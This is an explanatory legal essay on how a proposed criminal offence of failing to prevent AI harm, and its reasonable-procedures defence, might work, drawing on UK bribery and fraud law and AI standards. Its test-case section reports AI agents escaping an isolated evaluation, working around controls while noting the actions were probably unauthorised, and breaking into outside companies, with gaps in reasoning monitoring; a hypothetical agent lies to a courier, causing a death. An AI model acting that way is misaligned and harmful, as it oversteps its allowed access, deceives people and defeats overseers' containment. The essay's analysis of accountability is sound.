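# What adequate safety procedures would mean in an offence of failing to prevent AI harm

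## The failure-to-prevent offence and its procedures defence

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that a company commits when a specified wrong happens in connection with its business, unless the company proves that it had proper procedures to prevent that wrong. This exception is called the procedures defence. The United Kingdom has offences of this kind for bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. Some lawyers want a version for artificial intelligence. An AI harm offence would make a company guilty when an AI system that it developed or deployed causes serious harm, unless the company proves that its precautions were good enough. No country appears to have such an offence in force as of December 2026, though Australia's government is considering one.

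Failure-to-prevent offences arose because large companies were hard to convict. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a company has no mind of its own. English courts traditionally looked for a person senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will" and treated that person's state of mind as the company's. Parliament has since widened the rule to include senior managers, but in a big firm the employee who pays a bribe may be far below that level. A prosecutor who could prove the bribe might still have no case against the company. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone at the top knew.

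### How the UK offences work

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, was the first failure-to-prevent offence in UK legislation, according to the government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*. A company commits the offence when a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent associated persons from bribing. Parliament used the same structure for tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025 (Home Office, *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA*, 2024).

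The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), illustrates the fraud offence with a company that has a permit to discharge limited amounts of waste into a river and must report its discharge data. The head of its technical department falsifies the monitoring system so that the company can pollute more without paying a penalty. The falsification can trigger the company's offence because it amounts to a fraud offence listed in the Act. The manager is "associated" with the company as an employee. Agents and subsidiaries also count as associated, as does anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. The manager must also intend to benefit the company or, in some cases, its clients.

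The prosecutor must prove those facts beyond reasonable doubt, but need not convict the manager first or show that any director ordered the fraud or knew of it. Once the facts are proved, the company is liable unless it proves that, at the time of the fraud, it had the procedures it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect, or that it was reasonable to have none. Lawyers generally read "adequate" in the Bribery Act the same way. The fraud offence covers only large organisations, those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The penalty is a fine. Section 199 creates no liability for individuals, although prosecutors can still charge the manager with the fraud itself.

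The prosecution normally has to prove everything in a criminal trial, but here the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. This is called a reverse burden. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, defended it in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). It argued that the prosecutor will already have proved a crime, which is some evidence that the company's procedures failed, and that the company knows those procedures far better than any outsider. It also argued that a conviction for failing to prevent a fraud or bribe implies less blame than one for the fraud or bribe itself, and that nobody loses their liberty. Some respondents to the Commission disagreed. GC100, which represents senior lawyers at large listed companies, objected that reverse burdens are generally contrary to justice and fairness.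 Alison Saunders, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, also wanted the prosecution to prove that the procedures fell short.

### Six principles for the procedures

Both Acts require ministers to publish guidance on what preventive procedures might look like, and the guidance for bribery and fraud uses the same six principles. The guidance is advisory, so a company that departs from it may still persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable. The Home Office also warns that even strict compliance may not be enough if a business faces unusual risks that it has not addressed. No government has written such guidance for an AI harm offence, so the AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

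| Principle | In a company guarding against fraud | In a company developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | The board rejects profit based on fraud, funds prevention and names who is responsible | The board names an executive who can postpone a model's release, and minutes its reasons if it overrules that person |
| Risk assessment | The company documents who could commit fraud and how, and keeps the document under review | Before a coding agent runs, staff record how it might leave its test environment and which outside systems it could then reach |
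| Proportionate procedures | Controls match the risk, the size of the business and its degree of control over each person | An agent with internet access and working passwords runs under live monitoring; a model that only summarises text gets lighter checks |
| Due diligence | The company vets agents, contractors and firms that it plans to buy | The developer checks for itself that a contractor's test environment is sealed before using it |
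| Communication | Staff receive training and have a safe channel for whistleblowing | Engineers learn which agent behaviour they must report, and can go over a manager's head to report it |
| Monitoring and review | The company looks for attempted fraud, investigates it and revises its controls | After an agent tries to get round a restriction, staff search old logs for similar attempts and change the controls before the next run |

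Risk assessment is especially important. The Home Office accepts that a company may sometimes reasonably decide to do nothing about a particular risk, provided that it records the decision and who made it, but considers that a company that never assessed its risks will rarely have acted reasonably. Risk assessment is also where the fraud guidance fits AI least well. The guidance recommends thinking about fraud in terms of opportunity (such as weak controls), motive (such as pressure to meet a target) and rationalisation (such as a culture that tolerates cheating). A developer can assess what opportunities an AI agent has, but motive and rationalisation are categories for people, so the developer would need another way to work out when a model is likely to misbehave.

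Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already produce documents that bear on several of these principles. (Laws usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training.) A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific use. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the developer's procedures or systems and reports what it finds. A company on trial would probably put forward all three, but none has special status under the existing UK offences, which concern bribery, tax evasion and fraud.

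### Why the UK offences miss an AI system's own conduct

Each UK offence requires a crime by a person. The law firm WilmerHale illustrates the consequence in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), where a listed company's AI system drafts an announcement that reports a profitable contract before anyone has signed it. The finance director knows that negotiations are continuing but approves the text anyway, assuming that a misstatement could pass as a system failure. Investigators would focus on what the director knew and whether the director acted dishonestly. The error's origin in the software would be largely irrelevant.

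The company in that scenario can be liable only because a human acted dishonestly. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud. If it deceives a customer without anyone's instructions, there is no crime that the company failed to prevent.

### Slabe's proposal

Slabe (2026) proposed an offence to fill that gap in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, previously led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia as a policy adviser. The article appeared in August 2026, a month after AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into other companies' systems.

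The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. It would not matter whether the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

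Parts of the proposal are still undeveloped. Slabe proposes no figure for the threshold. On a literal reading of "developed and deployed", a hospital that runs another firm's model would fall outside the offence, because it did not develop the model. The causal test also shifts within the article, from harm that the system "caused" to harm that it "caused or materially contributed to". The second wording could cover a chatbot that helps a human attacker, which the first might not. A parliamentary drafter could settle all of these points without changing the basic design.

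Tying the offence to harm is the bolder choice. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes an alternative. He argues that where a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's own. American law already holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, so this change would extend existing rules to AI. Slabe calls the idea elegant but rejects it. It takes no account of precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. Most crimes also require a state of mind, which an AI system does not have. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of injurious conduct, but Slabe expects such patterns to be hard to prove. If harm triggers the offence, prosecutors do not have to show that a machine's behaviour meets the elements of a crime written for people.

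That choice weakens the Law Commission's case for the reverse burden. The Commission relied partly on the fact that the prosecutor must first prove a crime. Under Slabe's offence the prosecutor proves harm and a connection to the company's system, and serious harm can happen without anyone having done wrong. The comparison with a graver underlying offence no longer applies either, since there is none. The argument from knowledge still applies, and it may be stronger for AI than for bribery, because the test results, logs and internal warnings that would show whether a developer took care are mostly in the developer's hands. Even so, the procedures defence would matter more than it does in a fraud case, because the court would consider whether the company was at fault only through that defence.

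For the same reason, Slabe wants to keep the defence rather than convict on harm alone. Slabe considers strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, a serious option for compensation claims and suitable for breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. But a criminal conviction is meant to condemn, and convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken that condemnation. It could also deter useful work, since AI has far wider benefits than an activity like transporting nuclear waste. Slabe describes the offence with this defence as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

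American precedent only partly supports such an offence. Slabe cites Supreme Court decisions of 1943 and 1975 that upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' conduct, subject to a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent it. Slabe acknowledges that those cases concerned individuals. Slabe's other example is the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. Congress made a company's poor compliance a crime in itself, but only if the failure is wilful, and Slabe would require prosecutors to prove much less than that.

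Slabe never defines "reasonable precautions". The article names no technical standard, no code of practice and no body that would write one, and it does not propose official guidance of the kind that accompanies the UK offences. Slabe reassures readers that a responsible lab which takes safety "sufficiently seriously" would have little to worry about. That is too vague to guide a company deciding whether to release a model, or a jury deciding whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

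### Official proposals

Governments and legislators have begun to consider criminal liability for AI companies, though not always through a failure-to-prevent offence. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. The offence would have depended on the content, whether or not harm followed. The amendments would also have made companies responsible for assessing and addressing risks before making a chatbot available (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). In April, MPs rejected the plan to criminalise developers (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). In the United States, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced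 models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Australia has come closest to Slabe's design. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government health system, and OpenAI revealed the breach in September (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it released 18 recommendations and accepted them all. They include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says the offence would apply to companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from engaging in harmful conduct. The government has said it will legislate separate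 mandatory safety standards, but the offence is still only an option and there is no bill for it.

Australian lawyers are divided on how much the offence would achieve. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, told Taylor (2026, *Humans or robots?*) that no criminal offence now covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence, but questioned whether criminal law can hold companies to account for behaviour that may be unpredictable. Michael Duffy of Monash University told Dynamic Business that it would be difficult to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expected civil penalties to be more useful, with criminal charges kept for reckless disregard of safety, as in workplace safety law. The public description of the offence leaves open whether the prosecutor would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable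 steps or the company would have to prove that it took them. How far Duffy's concern applies depends on which of them has to prove it. "Reasonable steps" also has no definition yet.

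## What a court would have to decide

A company argues the procedures defence only when its procedures have failed to prevent a bribe or damage by an AI system. It must persuade a jury that its precautions were still good enough. The Law Commission found it counterintuitive to call procedures "adequate" to prevent a bribe that somebody went on to pay, and thought the word made sense only on a strained reading.

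### Why one failure does not prove inadequacy

A court should accept that procedures can be adequate even though they failed to prevent the harm, although this strains the word's ordinary meaning. If every failure proved the procedures inadequate, no company could ever use the defence, and enacting it would have been pointless. The Bribery Act refers to procedures "designed to prevent" bribery, so a jury has to look at the system the company built and ran, not only at the occasion when it failed.

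The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, took this approach to an older defence in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A poster at a Tesco shop advertised a discount the shop was not giving, and the manager had failed to supervise the shop properly. The court overturned Tesco's conviction because the company had instructed and supervised its managers well, and one manager's lapse did not show that the company itself had failed to take precautions.

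*Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) gives a further reason to excuse such a company. Sound procedures are evidence that management made a type of wrongdoing unacceptable to most employees, or at least much harder to commit unnoticed. If the law gives credit for that, other companies have a reason to invest in prevention instead of covering up offences or putting all the blame on one employee. The argument applies fairly well to AI. Training a model against harmful conduct roughly corresponds to making wrongdoing unacceptable to staff, and monitoring makes it harder for the model to act unnoticed.

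A serious incident is evidence against the company. Nobody has reliable figures for AI, but suppose that half of all companies have good procedures and a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other half have poor procedures and a 10% chance. About one in eleven of the companies that have an incident in a given year will then have had good procedures. A jury that knew only about the incident would be right to suspect the company but wrong to convict it on that suspicion, because the defence exists to let companies with good procedures clear themselves.

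O'Sullivan argues in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* that English courts have in practice judged adequacy by results and with hindsight. Having procedures did not protect Standard Bank or Airbus from liability. Standard Bank had anti-bribery policies when it failed to prevent a suspected $6 million bribe to Tanzanian officials. Airbus held a certificate for the design of its compliance programme while its staff were deliberately evading it.

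However, both cases ended in deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend a case on conditions that a judge approves, so nobody argued the defence before a jury. O'Sullivan's own account also includes defects that someone could have found before the money moved. Standard Bank's policies were unclear, and the bank had not explained them to the relevant staff. A court can hold those defects against a company without relying on hindsight. The two cases are better evidence that courts care how procedures worked in practice than that any bad result defeats the defence.

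### Three ways to word the defence

In 2019 a House of Lords select committee reviewing the Bribery Act considered whether courts might read the word "adequate" so strictly that a company with reasonable procedures would still be convicted. It thought this very unlikely, because it expected any judge to tell the jury to take the circumstances into account, so it saw no need to amend the Act. But it wanted the official guidance to explain that "adequate" means nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances", and it preferred the latter wording for any new offence because its meaning is clearer.

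The government did not commit to changing the guidance. In the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019), it said the two phrases did not differ in substance, reported no problems with either, and promised to look again if any arose. The Law Commission agreed with the committee in 2022 and recommended "reasonable in all the circumstances" for future offences. It also wanted those offences to keep the exception for companies that reasonably had no procedures, for instance because their sector carries a negligible risk of the crime.

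The government was probably right that the choice between "adequate" and "reasonable" makes no difference for bribery, but it might for AI. A jury asked whether procedures were adequate may compare the precautions with the danger, whereas a jury asked whether they were reasonable may compare them with what anyone could fairly expect of the company. A firm guarding against bribery can usually satisfy both tests, since companies know how to control payments. But a developer might take every precaution known to its field and still be unable to contain a very capable model. Its procedures could then be reasonable without being adequate, unless the jury decided that the only reasonable course was not to run the model. A legislature that wants such a developer to be convicted should say so in the statute.

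Drafters could also require "all reasonable care", which neither the committee nor the Law Commission recommended. The statute in the Tesco case similarly demanded "all reasonable precautions" and "all due diligence". Slabe's proposed defence uses much the same language without the word "all". The omission matters because a company that took nine sensible precautions and missed a tenth may have had reasonable procedures overall, but it did not take all reasonable care. After an incident, prosecutors can nearly always find a sensible precaution that the company missed.

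Under a comparable test in health and safety law, an employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Crimeline's report of the Squibb appeal (2019) describes how a jury applied this test to the firm, which was accused of exposing people to asbestos. The jury convicted on one count and acquitted on the other. Squibb argued that the verdicts were inconsistent because nobody at the trial had distinguished between the steps needed to protect its employees and those needed to protect other people. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument. Jurors know from the wording of a defence which question to answer, but they do not explain their answer, so other companies learn little from it.

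### R v Skansen Interiors

The same problem limits *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), the first contested trial for failing to prevent bribery. The former managing director of Skansen, a small office refurbishment contractor, paid £10,000 to an employee of another company to win work and tried to arrange a further £29,000. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2018), a new chief executive became suspicious of the £29,000 and stopped it. Skansen then investigated, adopted a new anti-bribery policy, reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the police, and cooperated with both. The Crown Prosecution Service still charged the company. The legal news site JD Supra noted that this caused some surprise, because Skansen had reported itself and no longer traded.

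Skansen argued that its procedures were adequate for a small company working from one open-plan office. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance* reports that it also argued that its contracts prohibited bribery and allowed termination if bribery occurred, and that its managing director knew bribery was wrong. Skansen had also stopped the largest payment, which it offered as proof that its procedures worked.

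According to ABV Solicitors, the prosecution replied that nobody at Skansen was responsible for compliance, that the company had no record of training or compliance checks, and that it could not show what it had done when the Bribery Act came into force in 2011. The jury convicted Skansen, which by then had no assets to pay a fine.

Some of Skansen's arguments were weak on their face, since the man who knew the rules had broken them and the new chief executive's vigilance came too late to stop the first bribes. But no one can tell which points persuaded the jury. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* points out that a jury trial produces no judgment, and that the judge made no comment on what "adequate" means. O'Sullivan adds that the judge did not give the direction about surrounding circumstances that the Lords committee later assumed any judge would give.

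Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) concluded that the Skansen case left most questions about the defence unanswered. The case does suggest that good conduct after discovering bribery will not save a company that had few procedures in place beforehand. It does not show how many would have been enough, which a frontier developer would want to know because it would have far more procedures than Skansen did.

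### The July 2026 intrusions as a test case

The intrusions of July 2026 show what a jury would face in an AI case. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Its agents escaped an environment that should have isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered other outside services and OpenAI's own internal systems.

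OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

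Suppose that prosecutors had charged OpenAI under an offence like Slabe's, and had proved that its system caused harm above the threshold. To judge the defence, the jury would need to know:

- which risk OpenAI could have foreseen
- what precautions it had in place
- what comparable companies were doing
- what an extra precaution would have cost
- whether that precaution would have stopped the harm.

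Whether the risk was foreseeable depends partly on how broadly the jury describes it. OpenAI plainly foresaw that an agent might reach the internet, because it built the isolated environment to prevent that. It could argue that nobody expected agents with separate tasks to work together against another company. The prosecution would point to earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI dealt with a related security incident in early July and then restarted its evaluations.

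The people who led the response to that July incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. This might excuse them personally, but it would not help the company much, because preventive procedures are meant in part to get warnings to people who can act on them.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report, which both Axios and Forlini quote, that the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have, which comes close to admitting that the response fell short. A prosecutor would read the second version to the jury, and the defence would stress that OpenAI wrote both with the benefit of hindsight.

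OpenAI's precautions were substantial but uneven. It had tested the isolated environment before relying on it. Its systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal work by coding agents, but not these evaluations. The models also ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. There was a sensible reason for this, since a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses to hack, but it made isolation and monitoring more important. The missing monitoring is probably the hardest fact for the defence, because OpenAI was already using the tool elsewhere.

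The jury would have to decide whether monitoring would have stopped the harm. OpenAI believes that the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The jury should treat that estimate with caution, because OpenAI tested the system after learning what to look for. It would also need to know what the version available in early July would have caught. Even then, an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The lack of a firm rule about stopping may have mattered as much as the lack of monitoring.

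The existing UK offences do not require the prosecution to show that better procedures would have prevented the wrongdoing. A company with poor procedures is guilty even if good ones would not have stopped a determined employee from paying a bribe. The drafters of an AI harm offence would have to decide whether to keep that rule. If they kept it, the court would not have to speculate about what a model would have done under different controls, but it could convict a company for a lapse that did not contribute to the harm.

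The jury would need to know the cost of the particular step OpenAI left out, such as extending its monitoring to one more group of tests or suspending an evaluation after an alert. OpenAI reports that its response to the incident as a whole has been expensive. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to safety and security work. It gives no separate figure for the wider monitoring or the suspension, though both look far cheaper than holding up its main research.

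American negligence law weighs such costs with a simple formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If suspending an evaluation costs $1 million and the harm would cost $100 million, the company should suspend it whenever doing so lowers the probability of the harm by more than one percentage point. A jury could estimate the cost of a pause, but the probability would be much harder to estimate because there was almost no public record of such incidents before July 2026. The jury would also have to consider the loss that OpenAI could have foreseen, which may be greater than the loss that occurred. Forlini points out that a similar breach could have hit a bank or a hospital.

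Other developers' experience would help both sides. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, beginning in April (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta then disclosed that one of its models, told to attack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside testing contractor, had wrongly given the models internet access in Meta's case and in all three of Anthropic's.

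OpenAI could argue from this that even careful developers had failures of this kind. The prosecution could reply that a whole industry can be careless, and that the cases differ. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, Anthropic maintains that its model mistook the real systems for part of the exercise and never deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked around controls, and some noted in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised.

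The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen, since both companies disclosed them only afterwards. Anthropic's review did find three affected organisations in 141,000 runs. That is a low rate, but a company that runs tests on that scale should expect rare failures and plan for them.

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the company itself. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June, which would be central to the case. A prosecutor could demand the internal records, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August.

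### The yardstick the jury lacks

Even if both sides agreed on everything that happened, the jurors would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer in July 2026 would have monitored every evaluation of this kind, and how quickly it would have stopped one after an alert. Hardly any jurors will have tested an AI agent's hacking ability, so they could not rely on their own experience the way they can in a careless driving case.

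Guidance modelled on the six principles for bribery and fraud would help only a little. It would lead the jury to ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk and monitored its systems, but would not help them decide how much monitoring was enough. Even for bribery, the Ministry of Justice thought the government would be wrong to suggest procedures likely to provide a good defence, and told companies to consult their own advisers.

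More specific guidance for AI testing was only starting to appear when the intrusions came to light. Irregular was writing a paper on best practice for containing models and running cybersecurity evaluations safely, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and the White House had just finalised a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Neither would be a fair standard for judging what OpenAI did in June. Each side would call experts to describe good practice, and the jury would have to choose between them without an agreed rule on when to monitor or stop an evaluation.

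## Technical standards and risk management frameworks as the benchmark

A jury that wanted a rule on when to monitor an AI agent, or when to stop a test, might look for one in a technical standard. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, though a law or contract can require them to. A standard is attractive to a defendant because somebody wrote it before the harm happened, so the prosecution cannot easily claim that the company invented the benchmark for the trial.

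How much a standard helps depends on what it measures. A performance standard sets a limit and a way of testing against it. A fire door, for example, might have to hold back flames for 30 minutes in a furnace. A management-system standard requires the company that makes the door to have a policy, give people clear responsibilities, assess its risks, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. A company with an excellent management system can still make a bad door if its managers choose the wrong test or accept a poor result.

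A performance standard for AI agents would make the jury's job much easier. Suppose the standard allowed cybersecurity evaluations to compromise no more than one outside organisation in every 100,000 runs. Anthropic's review found three compromised organisations in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, so Anthropic would have failed. Under a limit of one in 10,000 it would have passed comfortably, so the verdict would depend on where somebody chose to set the limit.

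Developers would also struggle to prove in advance that they met a strict limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without an incident, more than twice as many as Anthropic reviewed. Even that result would be weak evidence if the model's later work differed from the test runs.

There was little evidence for setting limits in late 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safeguards on general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report*. They found that it was often uncertain how well safeguards prevented harm, partly because developers were building and releasing models too quickly for anyone to test them under realistic conditions. Developers did publish figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate had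 fallen slightly over time, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Limiting that rate to 50% would have offered little reassurance, and few if any leading models could have met a limit of 1%.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

The best-known general documents on AI risk are about management. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, both still drafts, the most notable voluntary frameworks then under development.

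Schuett also quotes ISO's general definition of risk management: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". Conformity with documents of this kind is likewise evidence about the organisation. It may show that a developer has a sensible process for deciding whether to release a model, but it does not show that the developer decided correctly about a particular model, because none of the three documents sets the level of risk at which a company has to stop.

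That evidence would have mattered a great deal in the Skansen case, because a company with so few procedures would have failed almost any management-system standard. Such a standard is much less useful for judging OpenAI, because the dispute would be about whether substantial precautions went far enough.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

European law gives some standards a stronger effect. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission asks these bodies to write the standards and reviews the results. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to each standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The law automatically treats a company that relies on a harmonised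 standard as complying with the corresponding legislation. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, calls this the "presumption of conformity". Article 40 of the AI Act applies it to high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The standards for high-risk AI are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested them from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. Digital Policy Alert reports that they adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The rest were still in development that month. In late November the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development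 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time.

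EN 18286 would change fairly little for a company using the procedures defence, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the two bodies' first standard "changes everything". EN 18286 specifies a quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists other requirements separately, including human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets a presumption that its management system meets the Act, but not that its product is accurate or secure.

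A company would not be at fault simply for ignoring a harmonised standard. The CEN draft allows a provider to meet the Act's requirements in other ways, including through its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that bases its solution on an in-depth assessment of the risks of that use. Such a company loses the presumption of conformity and has to prove that it meets the requirements, but its precautions may be better than the standard's.

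Even full compliance with the Act would not prove that a system was safe. Schuett, writing about the 2021 proposal, points out that the Act assumes some risks will remain after a provider has met the other requirements. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to identify those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Some risk will remain even after the provider has taken all its chosen precautions, and a jury considering the procedures defence would have to decide whether the company was entitled to accept this residual risk.

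Frontier developers get less help from this system than makers of high-risk products do. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead referred their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

The timing of the Act's duties also poorly fits a case like the July 2026 intrusions. High-risk systems have to comply when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, whereas OpenAI's agents caused damage during an internal test. EN 18286 covers design and testing, but mainly as steps towards a finished system that complies with the Act.

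### Turning conformity into a defence

The presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act, so it would not decide a prosecution for an AI harm offence in England or Australia. A defendant there could still offer its conformity as evidence. A legislature could go further and create a safe harbour, which would protect any developer from liability if it followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

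A safe harbour for companies that conform to a framework would give them certainty and spare courts some of the argument between experts. But if the framework lets each company choose how much risk to accept, the safe harbour would protect a company that accepted a great deal. A narrower, safer rule could treat conformity as proof that the company had a process for assessing and controlling risk, and leave the jury to decide whether the resulting precautions were good enough. The company would still save time proving routine matters.

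### One clause in court

Clause 4.3 of the draft EN 18286 shows how much a management-system standard leaves open to argument. It requires a provider to decide which AI systems its quality management system covers and to define that management system's boundaries, taking into account the legal requirements and the intended purpose of its AI systems. The draft was open to revision, so the final wording may differ.

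*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the kind of case that could test this clause. A user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime, partly by using online labour platforms to hire people who may not know that anything is wrong.

Suppose a leasing company tells an AI agent to recover equipment from a clinic that has stopped paying. The agent hires a courier and falsely claims that the clinic has agreed to the collection. The courier takes away a dialysis machine, and a patient dies after missing treatment. Prosecutors charge the agent's developer with failing to prevent AI harm. The developer responds that it followed EN 18286, a standard that a company can adopt voluntarily even if its product is not high-risk.

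The developer has a reasonable argument. Its management system covered the agent. Its sales material described a tool that sends reminders and books collections by agreement, so the developer designed its checks around that purpose, as clause 4.3 directs. The draft also lists interfaces among the boundaries a provider can set. The developer therefore treated the labour platform as someone else's system and did not monitor what the agent told the people it hired there.

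The prosecutor would ask why the boundary excluded the danger. The developer had built the agent to spend money and hire strangers, so the developer needed to consider what the agent could do with those powers as well as what the sales material promised. The draft defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", which is wide enough to include an agent that lies to a courier.

The two sides would also argue about foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The leasing company asked for something lawful, so it did not misuse the agent. The developer could argue that the agent's lie therefore fell outside the misuse it had to plan for. The prosecutor would reply that the agent was interacting with another system, the labour platform, when it lied. The wording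 supports either reading, probably because the drafters were thinking of products that people misuse rather than products that depart from their instructions.

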